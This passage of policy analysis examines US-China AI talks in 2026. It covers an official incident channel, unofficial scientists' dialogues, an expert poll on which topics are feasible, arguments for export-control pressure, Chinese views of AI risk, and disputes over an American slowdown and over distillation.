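The governments took up similar topics soon afterwards. About a week after the report, the presidents agreed on an incident channel. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also said the dialogue was meant to prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems.

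One participant had sent the Trump administration a proposal along these lines, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it had shown no sign of gaining traction. According to Berkowitz, Bessent nevertheless focused on creating the channel when he met Chinese officials on 20 September. Officials may have taken up the proposal within days, but Bessent's team more likely got the idea elsewhere, because hotlines between rivals are not new and OpenAI's agents had just given both governments a reason to want one. However, insiders had also expected very little on AI from the summit, so they may not have known what Bessent was preparing.

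Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs the digital-economy dialogue. A year earlier, that dialogue's delegates had asked for official AI talks and compatible testing methods. The speech shows that the committee has access to him, but a treasury secretary has many other reasons to be interested in the committee, such as its members' concern with trade.

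The understanding on military decisions resembles a proposal by Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua to extend human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons. But if Chinese officials had brought the idea to the summit, it would be odd for the Chinese account to leave it out.

No participant in the scientists' dialogues is publicly known to have joined either official delegation. The public evidence therefore shows that unofficial participants gave advice and discussed several of the relevant subjects before the official talks, but not that they put any of those subjects on the official agenda.

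Sometimes the influence runs the other way. On 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, American party representatives, strategists and business people met Chinese officials and scholars in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes the meeting without mentioning AI. *Trung Quốc - Mỹ tìm kiếm hướng hợp tác trong lĩnh vực AI* (Minh Phương, 2026) reports that the next day Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the visitors that the two countries should cooperate more in areas including AI, and objected to defining security too broadly. Wang probably hoped the visitors would repeat this in Washington.

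### Two groups of experts, twelve topics

In 2026 the former diplomat Jay Kimmel asked two groups of experts what official AI talks could achieve. One group had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was doing Track 2 work on AI safety. He asked both to score twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between governments could make meaningful progress, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

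The groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable. But the former negotiators rated only two of the twelve topics above 50% for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, which companies in both countries rely on. The Track 2 participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

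Kimmel does not say how many people answered the poll, and averages from a small group could easily be misleading. In a group of five, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 would raise the average by 0.6. He also does not explain how a scale of 1 to 5 becomes a percentage. If 1 means no chance and 5 means certainty, 50% corresponds to a score of 3. If he divided the scores by 5, it corresponds to 2.5, and a topic that averaged 2.8 would pass only under this second method. The direction of the gap is probably more reliable than the number of topics that passed the 50% line.

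The gap may reflect different experiences. A former negotiator has seen governments cancel meetings, argue over single words and sign promises that nobody could enforce. Kimmel cites the 2015 promise by both countries not to steal trade secrets through hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. The promise soon failed because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. Track 2 participants have more often seen Chinese and Western scientists agree within two or three days, and may expect officials to act more like scientists than officials actually do.

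Selection could produce the same gap. People who thought such talks were hopeless would be unlikely to give up their holidays for them, and those who attend have an interest in believing that the talks are useful. The negotiators have their own bias. Most of their experience comes from subjects such as trade, hacking and military contacts, so they may underestimate how much a common danger could change Chinese behaviour. They may also have heard little recent Chinese thinking on AI, which the Track 2 group hears regularly.

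The official dialogue could show which group judged better. If the governments make progress on three or more of the twelve topics over the next two years, the former negotiators were probably too pessimistic. The first results are ambiguous. The understanding that Bessent described is close to nuclear risk, one of the two topics the negotiators considered feasible, but his account is the only evidence for it.

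When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state groups; and nuclear risk. He recommends starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them technically and neither government wants a terrorist group to succeed. The IDAIS scientists had chosen much the same topics in London that April.

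### McGuire's case for pressure

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Before the May summit, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. But he thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States, and sees safety talks as a way to get access to American technology. He cites the mismatched delegations at the 2024 Geneva talks, and Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

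He would limit any dialogue to safety and tighten export controls at the same time. He estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI and that stricter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and would be more likely to keep its promises because it would expect the Americans to catch it cheating. He rejects the alternatives of helping China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for a disaster to change its mind.

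The strongest reply is that a country that is behind may try to catch up before it negotiates. Kimmel writes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating controls from a weaker position, and he considers this the closer parallel to AI. If he is right, a wider lead would make Beijing build faster and talk less. McGuire points out that the Americans and Soviets signed the Hotline Agreement and the test-ban treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles. This supports his view for modest agreements, but the two countries did not limit the missiles themselves until 1972, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up.

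McGuire also called human control of nuclear weapons "a class of one", because he could think of no other military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Six months later Bessent announced an understanding covering all major military operations. If that understanding is real, McGuire was too pessimistic. But it may have been easy to reach, because a commander who approves an operation and lets machines do the rest gives up very little of AI's advantage.

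The events of November partly support his advice. The United States tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still took part. But this was far from the "maximum pressure" he wanted. The United States still licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and the talks ran through the trade mechanism he would presumably have avoided.

His position is less hostile to unofficial talks than it looks. He concedes that a dialogue between the governments could build relationships and prepare for later negotiations. Unofficial dialogues can do both without giving China any official concession. His argument is a much better reason to doubt that agreements will come quickly than to stop scientists from meeting.

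Scott Singer of Carnegie thinks the risks have become serious enough to make dialogue unavoidable. In effect, he expects AI itself to provide the shock that McGuire thinks China has not had. Events that year partly support him, since the governments agreed on an incident channel about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. But danger can bring governments to talk without leading them to agree on anything useful. The new channel still has no defined purpose, whereas the Soviet-American hotline was a working line between Washington and Moscow.

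### What Chinese leaders fear

Another doubt is that the two governments may want protection from different things. Several experts told Olcott and colleagues that Americans mostly discuss future existential risks and how to stop AI from escaping control, while Chinese regulators focus on present problems such as hacking and politically sensitive content. A person familiar with the regulators' thinking said strict supervision did not serve China's interests while it was still catching up.

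The mood in Chinese companies seems similar. An investor in two Chinese language-model developers said he hardly heard safety mentioned at investors' meetings. An executive said that DeepSeek and Moonshot wanted to build AI as generally capable as people, but assumed the Americans would do it first and would have to answer the ethical questions. If most Chinese companies think that way, the company researchers at unofficial meetings may be unusual among their colleagues, and Western participants could easily overestimate how widely their concerns are shared.

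Chinese officials had nevertheless begun to say more about risk. On 13 September the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's main civilian intelligence service, published one of the broadest warnings yet from a senior Chinese authority. A person close to Chinese regulators told the reporters that it was a signal to Washington that there was room to talk about AI at the summit. The reporters' summary of the warning mentions cyberattacks, data theft, political instability and military conflict, but not loss of control. China's new safety framework, published the next day, did warn about loss of control. The two governments could therefore begin with hacking, which both recognise as a danger, and leave the harder argument about loss of control to the scientists.

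Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, expects such modest results. In The Straits Times article, he says that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and that Trump feels free to allow talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, American interest in the talks depends on a lead that Chinese companies are trying hard to eliminate. But the talks could be useful without a treaty. An agreement on what to say in the first hour after an AI accident would need no inspectors, and both governments would want to keep it whoever was ahead.

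### Xiao Qian and the price of an American slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading American laboratories to slow down. He wanted any slowdown to include measures to preserve the American lead over China, such as limits on advanced chips and action against distillation. Xiao Qian told Olcott and colleagues that the essay worried and disappointed Chinese experts. She said they wanted to work with Americans on the most advanced risks, and Amodei had given the impression that there was less room for cooperation than they had thought. She also said that tying the issue to national security made cooperation harder.

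The Chinese party newspaper Global Times attacked the essay more bluntly. It quoted an unnamed expert saying that Amodei was turning a global problem into a contest in which one side must lose, and that his motives were mainly commercial. Amodei's company would benefit if Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

His best defence is that a developer can wait only if it has a large enough lead. McGuire estimated that American laboratories were about eight months ahead. If they paused for six months to study a dangerous model while Chinese developers continued, their lead would shrink to two months, and many in Washington would call the pause reckless. With an 18-month lead, the same pause would leave them a year ahead. An American who wants a slowdown and doubts that China would join one therefore has a reason to support chip controls.

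From Beijing's perspective, this means China should accept a longer delay so that the United States has time to be cautious. The Chinese government would get no promise that the Americans would use their lead for safety or share what they learned. Xiao's objection is strongest here. A joint slowdown would not require a large American lead, but each country would have to check that the other had slowed down, and the methods for checking are still immature.

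Distillation makes that harder to discuss. In September the National Security Agency and other American agencies accused Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of the practice, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Sun Chenghao replied that crediting Chinese progress to distillation created security fears and political pressure that hindered cooperation. He has a point about the pressure, but if the accusation is true, an American laboratory has good reason to hesitate before letting Chinese testers ask its newest model thousands of questions, because they would be collecting the same kind of material that distillation requires. An agreement to limit the number of questions and delete the answers might reduce that fear, and technical staff could work one out more easily than trade negotiators.

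### Are the unofficial talks still worth having?

Now that the governments are talking, unofficial dialogues need a better justification than being the only channel available. Kimmel reports the criticism that both governments may want official talks without taking any action, because a dialogue looks responsible, gives them something to include in a summit document and postpones binding rules. The criticism also applies to unofficial dialogues, which could help the governments avoid acting by letting each point to its scientists' good relations with scientists in the other country.

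But the governments still lack the knowledge they need. Kimmel observes that both were only beginning to form positions and recruit people who could work with their own laboratories on policy. Someone has to propose a definition of an AI incident, decide what evidence would convince the other side that an intrusion was accidental, and write realistic scenarios for how a military AI error could spread. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios in which AI mistakes start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Scientists and retired officers could do this work together without committing their governments.

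Governments could also consult their own experts. Kimmel wants Washington to invite public comments on the AI talks, as it did for the new US-China Board of Trade. He would ask which safety efforts fail without the other government, and what early signs of danger the newest open models show. This would cost little, and laboratories and universities could respond within weeks. But Chinese scientists could hardly answer a call from Washington, and few Americans would answer one from Beijing, so the two groups would still need somewhere to compare their answers.
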